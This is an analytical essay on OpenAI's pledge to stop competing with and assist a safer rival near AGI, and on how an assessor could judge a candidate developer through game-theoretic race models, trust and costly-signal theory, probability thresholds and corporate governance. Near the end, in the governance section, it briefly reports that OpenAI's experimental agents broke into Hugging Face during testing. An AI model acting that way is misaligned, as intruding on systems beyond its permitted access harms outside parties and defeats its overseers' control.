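# How one AI developer could judge whether another is fit to receive its help

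## What is the promise to assist a safer rival, and why would anyone make it?

In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The assist clause, in the Charter's passage on long-term safety, is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first and is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".

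Acting on the clause means judging another organisation. Here, the assessor is the developer deciding whether to help, and the candidate is the developer it is judging. Today both would almost certainly be frontier developers, companies that build some of the most capable AI models. These companies publish material an assessor could read, including safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card is the report a developer releases with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI did not tie the clause to either kind of document, or to anything else an assessor could check.

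### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the late stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". At that stage, several developers would be near the goal, and each could finish sooner by testing less. OpenAI had no objection to competing before then, and held in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. It planned to compete up to a certain point and then stop if certain conditions were met.

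One condition is that the candidate is close to building AGI. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the only numerical test in the clause, but OpenAI offered it tentatively and did not say whose forecast would count. The candidate's engineers, the assessor's and an outside forecaster could easily disagree about whether the chance is above fifty per cent, especially since "most economically valuable work" has no agreed measure.

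The other condition is fitness, for which OpenAI gave no threshold. "Safety-conscious" seems to concern conduct, such as how thoroughly a project tests and what it will delay or abandon. "Value-aligned" seems to concern aims, such as what the project wants AGI for and who would benefit. A project could have one quality without the other. For example, a laboratory might test meticulously while building AGI to entrench one government, or a charity with the right values might be in too much of a hurry to be careful. One can guess at the values OpenAI had in mind from the rest of the Charter, in which it committed itself to benefiting all of humanity, avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power", and minimizing conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. But OpenAI did not offer these commitments as a test for others, and an assessor who used them that way would still have to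 decide how much of each is enough.

OpenAI left the rest to "case-by-case agreements". An agreement needs two parties, so a candidate could refuse inspection or refuse the help. OpenAI did not say whether its board, its chief executive or an outside panel would judge candidates. It also set no procedure, no right of appeal for a candidate it turns down, and no rule for a candidate that qualifies and then changes.

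Some of this vagueness is defensible. In 2018 nobody could know which organisations would end up near AGI or what careful practice would look like by then, and a rigid test might have excluded good candidates. But the vagueness also lets a developer with strong reasons to keep going interpret the conditions under which it must stop.

### Why a developer might give up a race

In its Charter, OpenAI says it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to bring about AGI that benefits everyone. This is a short version of the argument that a developer that cares mainly about the outcome should prefer coming second to a careful rival over winning recklessly.

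A formal version appeared before the Charter in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

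Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. Against this stands the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Identical teams each win one time in n, so that cost is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when gain and cost balance, at

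s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if µ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

No team wants a disaster, but when µ = 1 and the enmity e = 1, two teams each settle on s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

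The assist clause fits this formula rather well. A developer that stops competing lowers n, and one that judges its rival value-aligned in effect sets e low, because it would lose little if the rival won. The case for withdrawing is clearer when every team knows every other team's capability. The top team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a ceiling of 1. If the runner-up withdraws, that lead is measured from the third-place team instead, so the leader can take more care. Armstrong and colleagues proposed building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to reduce the danger.

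Knowledge of capabilities makes the race in the model more dangerous. In the two-team example with µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds when all capabilities are public. This is awkward for the clause, because nobody can apply a two-year trigger without studying how far along the candidate is. An assessor that looks closely, finds the candidate just ahead and then declines to help may have made the race more dangerous.

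The model also leaves out differences in values and attitudes to safety, which an assessor has to judge. Its teams differ only in capability. They are all equally hostile to one another and calculate how much precaution to take, so a leader becomes more careful as soon as the competitive pressure drops. A real leader might be overconfident or indifferent to harm, and stay reckless after its rival had gone. Helping such a leader would only make an accident happen sooner. The argument for standing aside therefore depends on the leader being "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", two terms that OpenAI did not define.

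### Why shared caution is not enough

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why developers who all prefer caution might still not be cautious. The paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, cites the assist clause as an example of a step against a race to the bottom on safety.

They considered two companies, each of which can either develop AI responsibly or cut corners. Let p be the first company's estimate of the probability that the second will be responsible. Let a be its payoff if both are responsible, b if it alone is, c if it cuts corners while the other is responsible, and d if both cut corners. Responsibility is the rational choice for the first company only if

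p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

With the invented payoffs a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, a company prefers mutual caution to every other outcome, including taking advantage of a cautious rival. Even so, the inequality holds only when p is above two thirds. A company that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will be cautious will therefore cut corners, and a rival that reasons the same way will too, although both would have preferred to be careful together. If being cautious alone were less bad, with b = 1, the required confidence would fall to one half.

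Askell and colleagues drew from this inequality five ways to make cooperation more likely. The first is to increase trust, and the other four change the payoffs. They also argued that trust reinforces itself, because a company that gives others evidence of its conduct makes them more willing to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to cooperate too.

The assist clause requires more than cooperation in this sense. In their game, a company cooperates by keeping up its investment in safety, and it can still try to win. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help the other developer. If it misjudged that developer, it would have given up its own position and perhaps strengthened a careless rival, which is much worse than being the only cautious company.

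Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach in the next round, which keeps many of them honest. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game with a single round. The clause applies near the end of development, when few rounds remain, so an assessor needs most of its evidence before it commits. To lower the stakes, they suggested that developers open up to one another gradually, so that none has much to gain from a betrayal at any particular stage.

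### What helping could mean

OpenAI never specified what "assisting" would involve. The possibilities differ mostly in how far the assessor could take them back.

- Sharing safety research is the mildest. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* includes a call for frontier developers to agree on safety principles and exchange such research. An error about the recipient costs little here, since even a careless developer is probably better off with good safety methods. Joint work on benchmarks or safety datasets, which Askell and colleagues favoured where competition law permits it, ties the two sides together a little more.
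- Lending staff or computing power comes next. Askell and colleagues mentioned early access to the newest computing hardware as a possible reward for good conduct. An assessor can end a loan, but the candidate keeps whatever it has trained or learned in the meantime.
- Standing aside means that the assessor stops developing competing models. It could start again, though staff and customers may have left and the candidate will have moved on.
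- Handing over model weights is irreversible. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. No contract can reliably bring them back, so the candidate's security matters here as much as its intentions.
- Merging ends the assessor's existence as a separate organisation, and with it any power to withdraw. Armstrong and colleagues thought mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. The idea has had at least one brush with practice: OpenAI's board approached Anthropic, a rival frontier developer, about a merger in 2023.

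An assessor could reasonably exchange safety papers with a developer it would never give its weights to. But in the clause, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with" the other developer as well as "start assisting" it, so even the least it could do to keep the promise includes no longer competing.

### The clause since 2018

For some years OpenAI pointed to the clause as a sign of good faith. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It paraphrases the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety" and leaves out the words "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".

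The clause gained some official standing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company "will publish" the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The group also pointed out that the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. The wording agreed with California is also weak,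 because a company can publish a promise without doing much to prepare to keep it.

Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the assist clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit the company to stop competing.

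Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI was no longer willing to step aside. Altman neither mentioned nor withdrew the Charter, and the Charter page still carried the clause in late June 2026. But OpenAI's public policy agenda, published that month, described the company's work as guided by the five new principles and did not mention the Charter (OpenAI, 2026). Some observers argued that year that rivals' progress had already triggered the clause.

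A serious argument for dropping the clause is that uniting developers behind the leading project risks creating the concentration of power that the Charter itself warned against. Altman wrote that people should hold power over AI "in a decentralized way", and Euronews quoted a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wished "for no one to have the ring". If that is the goal, developers should not all back whichever project is in front. The race model supports keeping the clause, since more teams near the finish usually means less care from each. How much weight to give either consideration depends a good deal on what the leading project is like, and the clause leaves that judgment to the assessor.

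OpenAI has since proposed a different answer to its fear of a late race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that OpenAI wanted the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Under such a scheme, all developers would slow down together, and nobody would have to choose which one should win. Developers would still need to know whether their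 rivals were keeping to the limits, and as Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say who would check.

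## What makes a criterion good enough to decide on?

The two adjectives in the assist clause need different kinds of evidence. To judge whether a candidate is "safety-conscious", an assessor can look at what it tests, how it guards its models and which launches it has delayed. Whether it is "value-aligned" depends on its aims, which the assessor has to infer from its choices, and most choices are compatible with several aims. A developer might publish safety research to protect the public, to help with recruitment or to satisfy a regulator.

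### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. An assessor that hands a rival its model weights makes itself vulnerable in this way. Earlier researchers had listed up to ten qualities that make a party trustworthy, which the paper reduces to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

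These qualities match the clause only roughly. A safety-conscious candidate needs the ability to find a dangerous capability and enough integrity to follow its own rules when it finds one. A value-aligned candidate needs benevolence and principles that are acceptable as well as consistently applied. Mayer and colleagues noted that a party committed to profit at all costs would not count as having integrity, however consistently it acted, unless the trusting party accepted that principle.

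Each quality can vary independently of the others, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Ability is specific to a task, so a candidate's skill at training models is poor evidence that it can secure them. Mayer and his co-authors left open how far one quality can fall before the others can no longer make up for it. An assessor might set a gate, a minimum that the candidate must meet whatever its other strengths.

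Benevolence needs the most adapting. The 1995 model defines it as goodwill towards the trusting party, but a candidate that offers the assessor's shareholders generous merger terms has shown no concern for anybody else. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so the candidate's goodwill must extend to people who have no part in the agreement. Benevolence is also slow to establish. Mayer and his co-authors expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because one can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence comes from direct dealings. Rival developers have few direct dealings, so an assessor will usually know more about a candidate's integrity than about its goodwill.

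### Whose values count

OpenAI did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project should share. An assessor will find its own values easiest to apply, but the test can then favour candidates that resemble the assessor, with founders who have the same background and views on risk. The Charter points to humanity's values instead. People agree on rather little, so an assessor that took this standard seriously would end up with a short list of outcomes that almost everyone rejects.

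Values set by a democratic state could carry more authority than a company's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how governments signal a commitment to "democratic AI", which builds human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. It warned that such signals can cause a rift with partners who do not share those principles, and can expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

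A developer can also clash with its own elected government. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. An assessor that equates good values with deference to an elected government would count the refusal against Anthropic, while one that cares most about civil liberties would count it in the company's favour.

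The most defensible reading is probably a narrow one, in which the candidate does not intend to use AGI to harm people or to concentrate power, and accepts some outside check on whether it is doing so. Developers with quite different politics could meet that standard. The assessor would still have to infer intentions from behaviour.

### Five tests for a criterion

A criterion is worth relying on to the extent that it passes five tests:

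1. Someone outside the candidate can observe whether the candidate meets it.
2. A careless developer would find it expensive to fake.
3. The candidate cannot easily reverse it after receiving help.
4. Fit developers meet it much more often than unfit ones.
5. It predicts what the candidate will do under pressure, when caution costs time or money.

A published mission statement is observable, but it passes none of the other tests of a good criterion. OpenAI changed its own six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 revision deleted almost everything except the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

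Even a stable statement would be weak evidence, because nearly every company has one. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) found that 85 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a section on corporate culture on their websites, and that 70 per cent advertised integrity and respect. How often and how prominently companies advertised such values had no significant correlation with their performance. The paper also used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 US firms. Productivity and profitability were higher where employees thought their managers had integrity, even after controlling for job satisfaction. This doesn't prove causation, and profitability is very different from safety, but it suggests that an assessor should talk to a candidate's employees before relying on its website.

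The test of observability is harder to pass than it looks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Companies keep many of these details confidential for good reasons. The paper sets out four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an assessor has to accept some chance that the candidate is deceiving it, and should prefer criteria that the candidate could fake only if many of its people conspired.

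Most of what developers promise is a weak basis for a decision because they can reverse it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers write their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally. Some revisions are hard to notice. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in safety frameworks, records that Anthropic removed a commitment on deleting model weights. The company had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one. A commitment is harder to reverse if the company needs an outsider's consent to change it.

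Some criteria fail because every candidate meets them. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the US President in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company. An assessor can't distinguish the signatories by their signatures, but could compare how thoroughly each company puts the controls in place.

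The hardest criterion to assess in advance is how a developer will act under pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study that covers OpenAI and Meta, traces Meta's governance problems to the pressure to deploy AI quickly. Meta had structures for responsible AI, but they lost influence. An organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of how a developer will act, and an assessor would learn more from a decision on which safety and sales staff disagreed.

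A developer's good conduct can also depend on whether users check its products. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe products and users who choose how often to check them. A developer earns b in each round in which a user adopts its product, and pays either c to make the product safe or a penalty v if it does not. If, to use invented numbers, b = 4, c = 1 and v = 0.5, a developer whose users never check earns 3 a round from a safe product and 3.5 from an unsafe one. If users check every time and leave after one bad experience, the unsafe product earns 3.5 once and then nothing, an average of 0.35 a round over ten rounds. In the full model, safe products become widespread only when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

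A candidate with a spotless record may have been careful because customers and rivals would have punished carelessness. The assessor is one of those rivals. If it stopped competing, as it proposes to do, the candidate would feel less pressure to rush, which is the purpose of the clause, but would also have less to fear from being caught being careless. Evidence that the candidate showed restraint when nobody could have enforced it is therefore very valuable, though rare.

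### Costly signals

The test about faking comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education if every applicant wants to look productive. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't change their productivity, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the others y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

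If the education requirement y\* is 1.5, a less productive worker who meets it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the lower wage of 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and gets the education, so the employer can tell them apart. If the requirement were 0.8, everyone would meet it, and if it were 2.5, nobody would. The requirement separates the workers only if it is between 1 and 2.

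A signal is informative only if sending it is worse for an unfit developer than for a fit one. Expense alone is not enough, since a billion-dollar safety fund mostly shows that a developer has the money. A contract that lets outside auditors publish whatever they find is better evidence, because a careless developer risks having its worst practices exposed, while a careful one loses some staff time and perhaps suffers some embarrassment.

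*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that a signal can also work when sending it burdens honest and dishonest senders equally, provided the honest ones gain more from it. This is of little use to an assessor, because the reward here is help in reaching AGI first, and an unfit candidate may want that at least as much as a fit one.

CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, all of which a candidate could send:

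- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model. It is only as strong as the audience's willingness to punish a breach.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities. The candidate cannot get the money back, but it can stop using the facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in a data centre. They suit the assist clause well, because an assessor can notice when the payments stop.
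- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can offset them later. Research into more interpretable models is an example. Since a developer may recover the money through a better product, such research is weaker evidence of its motives.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into these categories. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its ability in cyberattacks. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access instead. Holding back its most capable model presumably cost Anthropic revenue, which a careless developer would have been reluctant to give up. But a company might also limit a launch because it is short of computing power, or because calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. The episode counts in Anthropic's favour, though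 it is hard to say by how much.

### What happens once candidates know the criteria

Any criterion that brings a reward invites imitation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applied Goodhart's law to AI developers. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The standard example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If an assessor counted safety papers, candidates would publish more of them, and if it counted audits, they would look for lenient auditors.

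Developers can mislead without lying. Rosenstock described companies that report a good score on one measure and leave out a bad score on a related one, and warned that they can "launder" signals through academic or government channels that seem more neutral. Developers can also mislead in good faith, because the people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere and still produce a document that is useless for predicting what the company will do.

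AI makes some signals easier to produce. A long and thoughtful risk assessment used to show that skilled people had spent weeks on the problem, but a language model can now draft one in an afternoon. *Undermining Mental Proof* argues more generally that AI weakens signals whose value lay in the thought they required.

After hiring, Spence's employer finds out how productive people are and revises its beliefs before the next round. An assessor might apply the clause only once, and would discover a mistake too late to use the lesson.

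The assessor can still make gaming harder. Rosenstock suggested looking at signals that companies give off in the ordinary course of business, and cited research in which communities using diverse methods were better at finding the truth. Conduct from before a candidate knew the criteria is especially useful. Keeping all the criteria secret would go too far, because candidates could not work toward meeting them and the assessor could quietly change them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria but withhold the details of the checks, such as which past incidents the assessor plans to investigate.

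### How sure the assessor needs to be

No criterion will make an assessor certain, so it needs to know how much doubt it can accept. Let catastrophe have probability r0 if the assessor gives no help, rF if it helps a fit candidate and rU if it helps an unfit one. Assume that helping a fit candidate lowers the risk and helping an unfit one raises it. If p is the probability that the candidate is fit, the risk after helping is

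p × rF + (1 − p) × rU

This is lower than r0 when

p > (rU − r0) / (rU − rF)

The fraction is the harm done by helping an unfit candidate, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of helping a fit one. The greater the harm relative to the benefit, the closer to certain the developer must be that the candidate is fit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10 per cent without help, 5 per cent with help to a fit candidate and 20 per cent with help to an unfit one. Helping an unfit candidate adds ten points and helping a fit one removes five, so helping reduces the expected risk only if the candidate's chance of being fit is above 10/15, or 67 per cent. An assessor that puts that chance at 60 per cent should still refuse, even though it thinks the candidate is probably fit.

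Evidence moves the assessor's estimate towards or away from the bar according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the candidate is fit divided by its probability if the candidate is unfit. Suppose the assessor starts at 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3, and so needs evidence with a ratio above 3 to pass the candidate. The candidate then lets an outside auditor publish without its approval, as 80 per cent of fit developers would but only 20 per cent of unfit ones. The ratio is 4, which raises the odds to 8 to 3, or 73 per cent, and the candidate passes. If it had instead signed a pledge that 60 per cent of fit developers and 50 per cent of unfit ones would sign, the ratio would be 1.2, the probability would rise only to 44 per cent, and the candidate would fail.

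The bar also depends on the kind of help, so it makes little sense to ask whether a developer is fit to receive help without saying which kind. With mild help, such as sharing safety research, the risk might be 9 per cent if the candidate is fit and 10.5 per cent if it is unfit. The bar is then 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent, and the candidate at 40 per cent passes before the assessor has gathered any evidence.

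The formula also bears on whether a candidate must be good in absolute terms or only better than the assessor. The relevant baseline is r0, the risk if the assessor does nothing, which includes the chance that the assessor or some third developer wins instead. If the assessor's own practices are poor and r0 is 15 per cent, the bar drops from 67 to 33 per cent. If r0 is 6 per cent, the bar is 93 per cent, so a developer that considers itself very cautious will almost never find a rival worth helping.

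An absolute standard still matters when there is an alternative to helping or refusing. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent without help, 50 per cent with help to a fit candidate and 70 per cent with help to an unfit one. The bar is then a 50 per cent chance that the candidate is fit. A candidate that is certainly fit clears it, but helping that candidate would still leave a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. If developers could agree to pause, the assessor ought to compare helping with pausing.

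### Why signals do not simply add up

An assessor with several pieces of evidence can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent among fit candidates and among unfit ones. Two such signals with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 16, raising the probability that a candidate is fit from 40 to 91 per cent.

Signals are seldom independent. Suppose that, among developers that accept an independent audit, 95 per cent of the fit ones and 90 per cent of the unfit ones also publish a detailed system card. Once the assessor knows about the audit, the system card has a likelihood ratio of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The two signals together then give a ratio of 4.2 instead of 16, and the probability that the candidate is fit rises to only 74 per cent. The assessor should therefore ask how well each new signal separates fit from unfit developers among those that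 have already sent the others.

The mistake of treating related evidence as independent is worst when the evidence is easy to produce. Ten pledges with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would, if independent, raise the probability that the candidate is fit from 40 to 80 per cent, well over the bar. But one communications department could have produced all ten. A candidate also chooses what to disclose, so the assessor has to consider what evidence it would expect from a fit developer but has not seen.

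### What the formula leaves out

Other developers will react to the assessor's decision. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more productive safety research lowers the risk, but laboratories then race faster and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. If the same share were lost after help to a fit candidate, the five-point benefit in the main example would shrink to between 3.3 and 3.7 points, and the bar would rise to between 73.0 and 75.2 per cent. The candidate that passed with a likelihood ratio of 4 has a 72.7 per cent probability of being fit, so it would narrowly fail.

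The formula also treats fitness as all or nothing, whereas Mayer and colleagues described trustworthiness as a continuum. And it assumes that a fit candidate stays fit. Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as AI systems change, and a new chief executive or a large investor could change a company's aims too. Giving help in stages addresses some of these problems, since each stage produces evidence for the next. But waiting is also risky if the candidate may be two years from AGI.

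Counting only catastrophes leaves out much of what "value-aligned" was meant to cover. A candidate that built AGI without any disaster but kept most of the benefits for its shareholders would count as a success under the formula. An assessor could widen the definition of catastrophe to include a permanent seizure of power, but that would still leave out ordinary unfairness.

The inputs are guesses as well. In the main example, changing the risk of helping an unfit candidate from 20 to 15 per cent lowers the bar to 50 per cent, and changing it to 30 per cent raises the bar to 80 per cent. So two people who agree about a candidate's character could still disagree about whether to help it, if one expects an unfit winner to do more damage.

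## Does a company's ownership and board structure protect its safety commitments?

A safety commitment is worth more to an assessor if the managers who made it cannot drop it on their own. Companies usually arrange this through their ownership and board rules, many of which outsiders can read in public filings. An assessor reading them needs to know:

- who can dismiss the chief executive, since nobody else has much hold over one who ignores warnings
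- who can stop a release, as opposed to advising against it
- who can change the rules, because a safeguard that shareholders can vote away lasts only as long as they like it
- who can sue to enforce the mission, and whether they would want to

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

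The law does not fix how much weight each interest should get, and courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. A board would probably be within its rights either to hold back a lucrative model for safety reasons or to release it after considering the risks. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* points out that the board also chooses which benefits and harms to report. Delaware requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders.

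Members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting the purpose. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter, argued that this leaves enforcement to shareholders, who have strong financial reasons to favour profit. Shareholders in an unlisted company must together hold 2 per cent of its shares to sue, a stake worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's value in October 2025. Once a company is listed on a stock market, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Listing would therefore let a small group of safety-minded investors bring a case, although the legal standard would still be lenient towards the directors.

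A company can easily give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI did so in 2024 without announcing the change. The legal form protects directors who want to be careful, but it gives an assessor little evidence that they will be.

### OpenAI: a foundation in control, run by the company's own directors

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled OpenAI's for-profit business since setting it up in 2019. It kept control in the October 2025 restructuring through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds those shares. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so the foundation's control over Sam Altman is indirect.

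The foundation also received 26 per cent of the company's ordinary equity, then worth about $130 billion. Its Class N rights do not depend on the size of this stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. This counts against Ebrahim's view that, with a 26 per cent stake, the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

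The foundation's stake does matter if investors turn against a director. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation objects, the other shareholders, who held 74 per cent at the time of the restructuring, would need nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds of the total. They could not have done it without Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent. Even if investors removed a cautious director, the foundation would choose the replacement.

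The foundation is not a neutral supervisor of the company, because so much of its wealth is in the company that it, too, has a reason to want growth. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would favour speed when the public needed caution.

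#### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's strongest safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a much stricter requirement than the ordinary duty to balance interests.

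According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He added that nobody had pushed back. This is real evidence that the committee has used its authority, though it would be stronger if outsiders knew which models were delayed, for how long and at what cost. A week's delay to a minor product would be weak evidence of how the committee would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

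OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. There is also no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". But the memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the foundation's directors haven't insisted on any.

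In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during testing, so a veto over releases would have come too late to prevent it. The committee's remit also covers model development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. An assessor should ask who can stop a training run or an internal test, and how quickly those people learn of problems.

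#### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. In a foundation vote to remove a company director, nine of the eleven voters would be that director's colleagues or the director. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and two hostile boards could indeed paralyse a company in an emergency. But the overlap leaves the foundation with few people who can look at the business from outside.

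The memorandum required that, within a year of the restructuring, the foundation have a second director who would serve only on its board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) until 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

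Appointing Christiano to OpenAI's board carried a public relations risk, which suggests the board wanted more than reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Still, one member cannot determine a committee's decisions alone. Christiano also remained an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

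Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An assessor should probably follow this advice and treat the appointment as some evidence of what the foundation wants, but very little evidence of what the company does.

#### Who can change the arrangement, and who can enforce it

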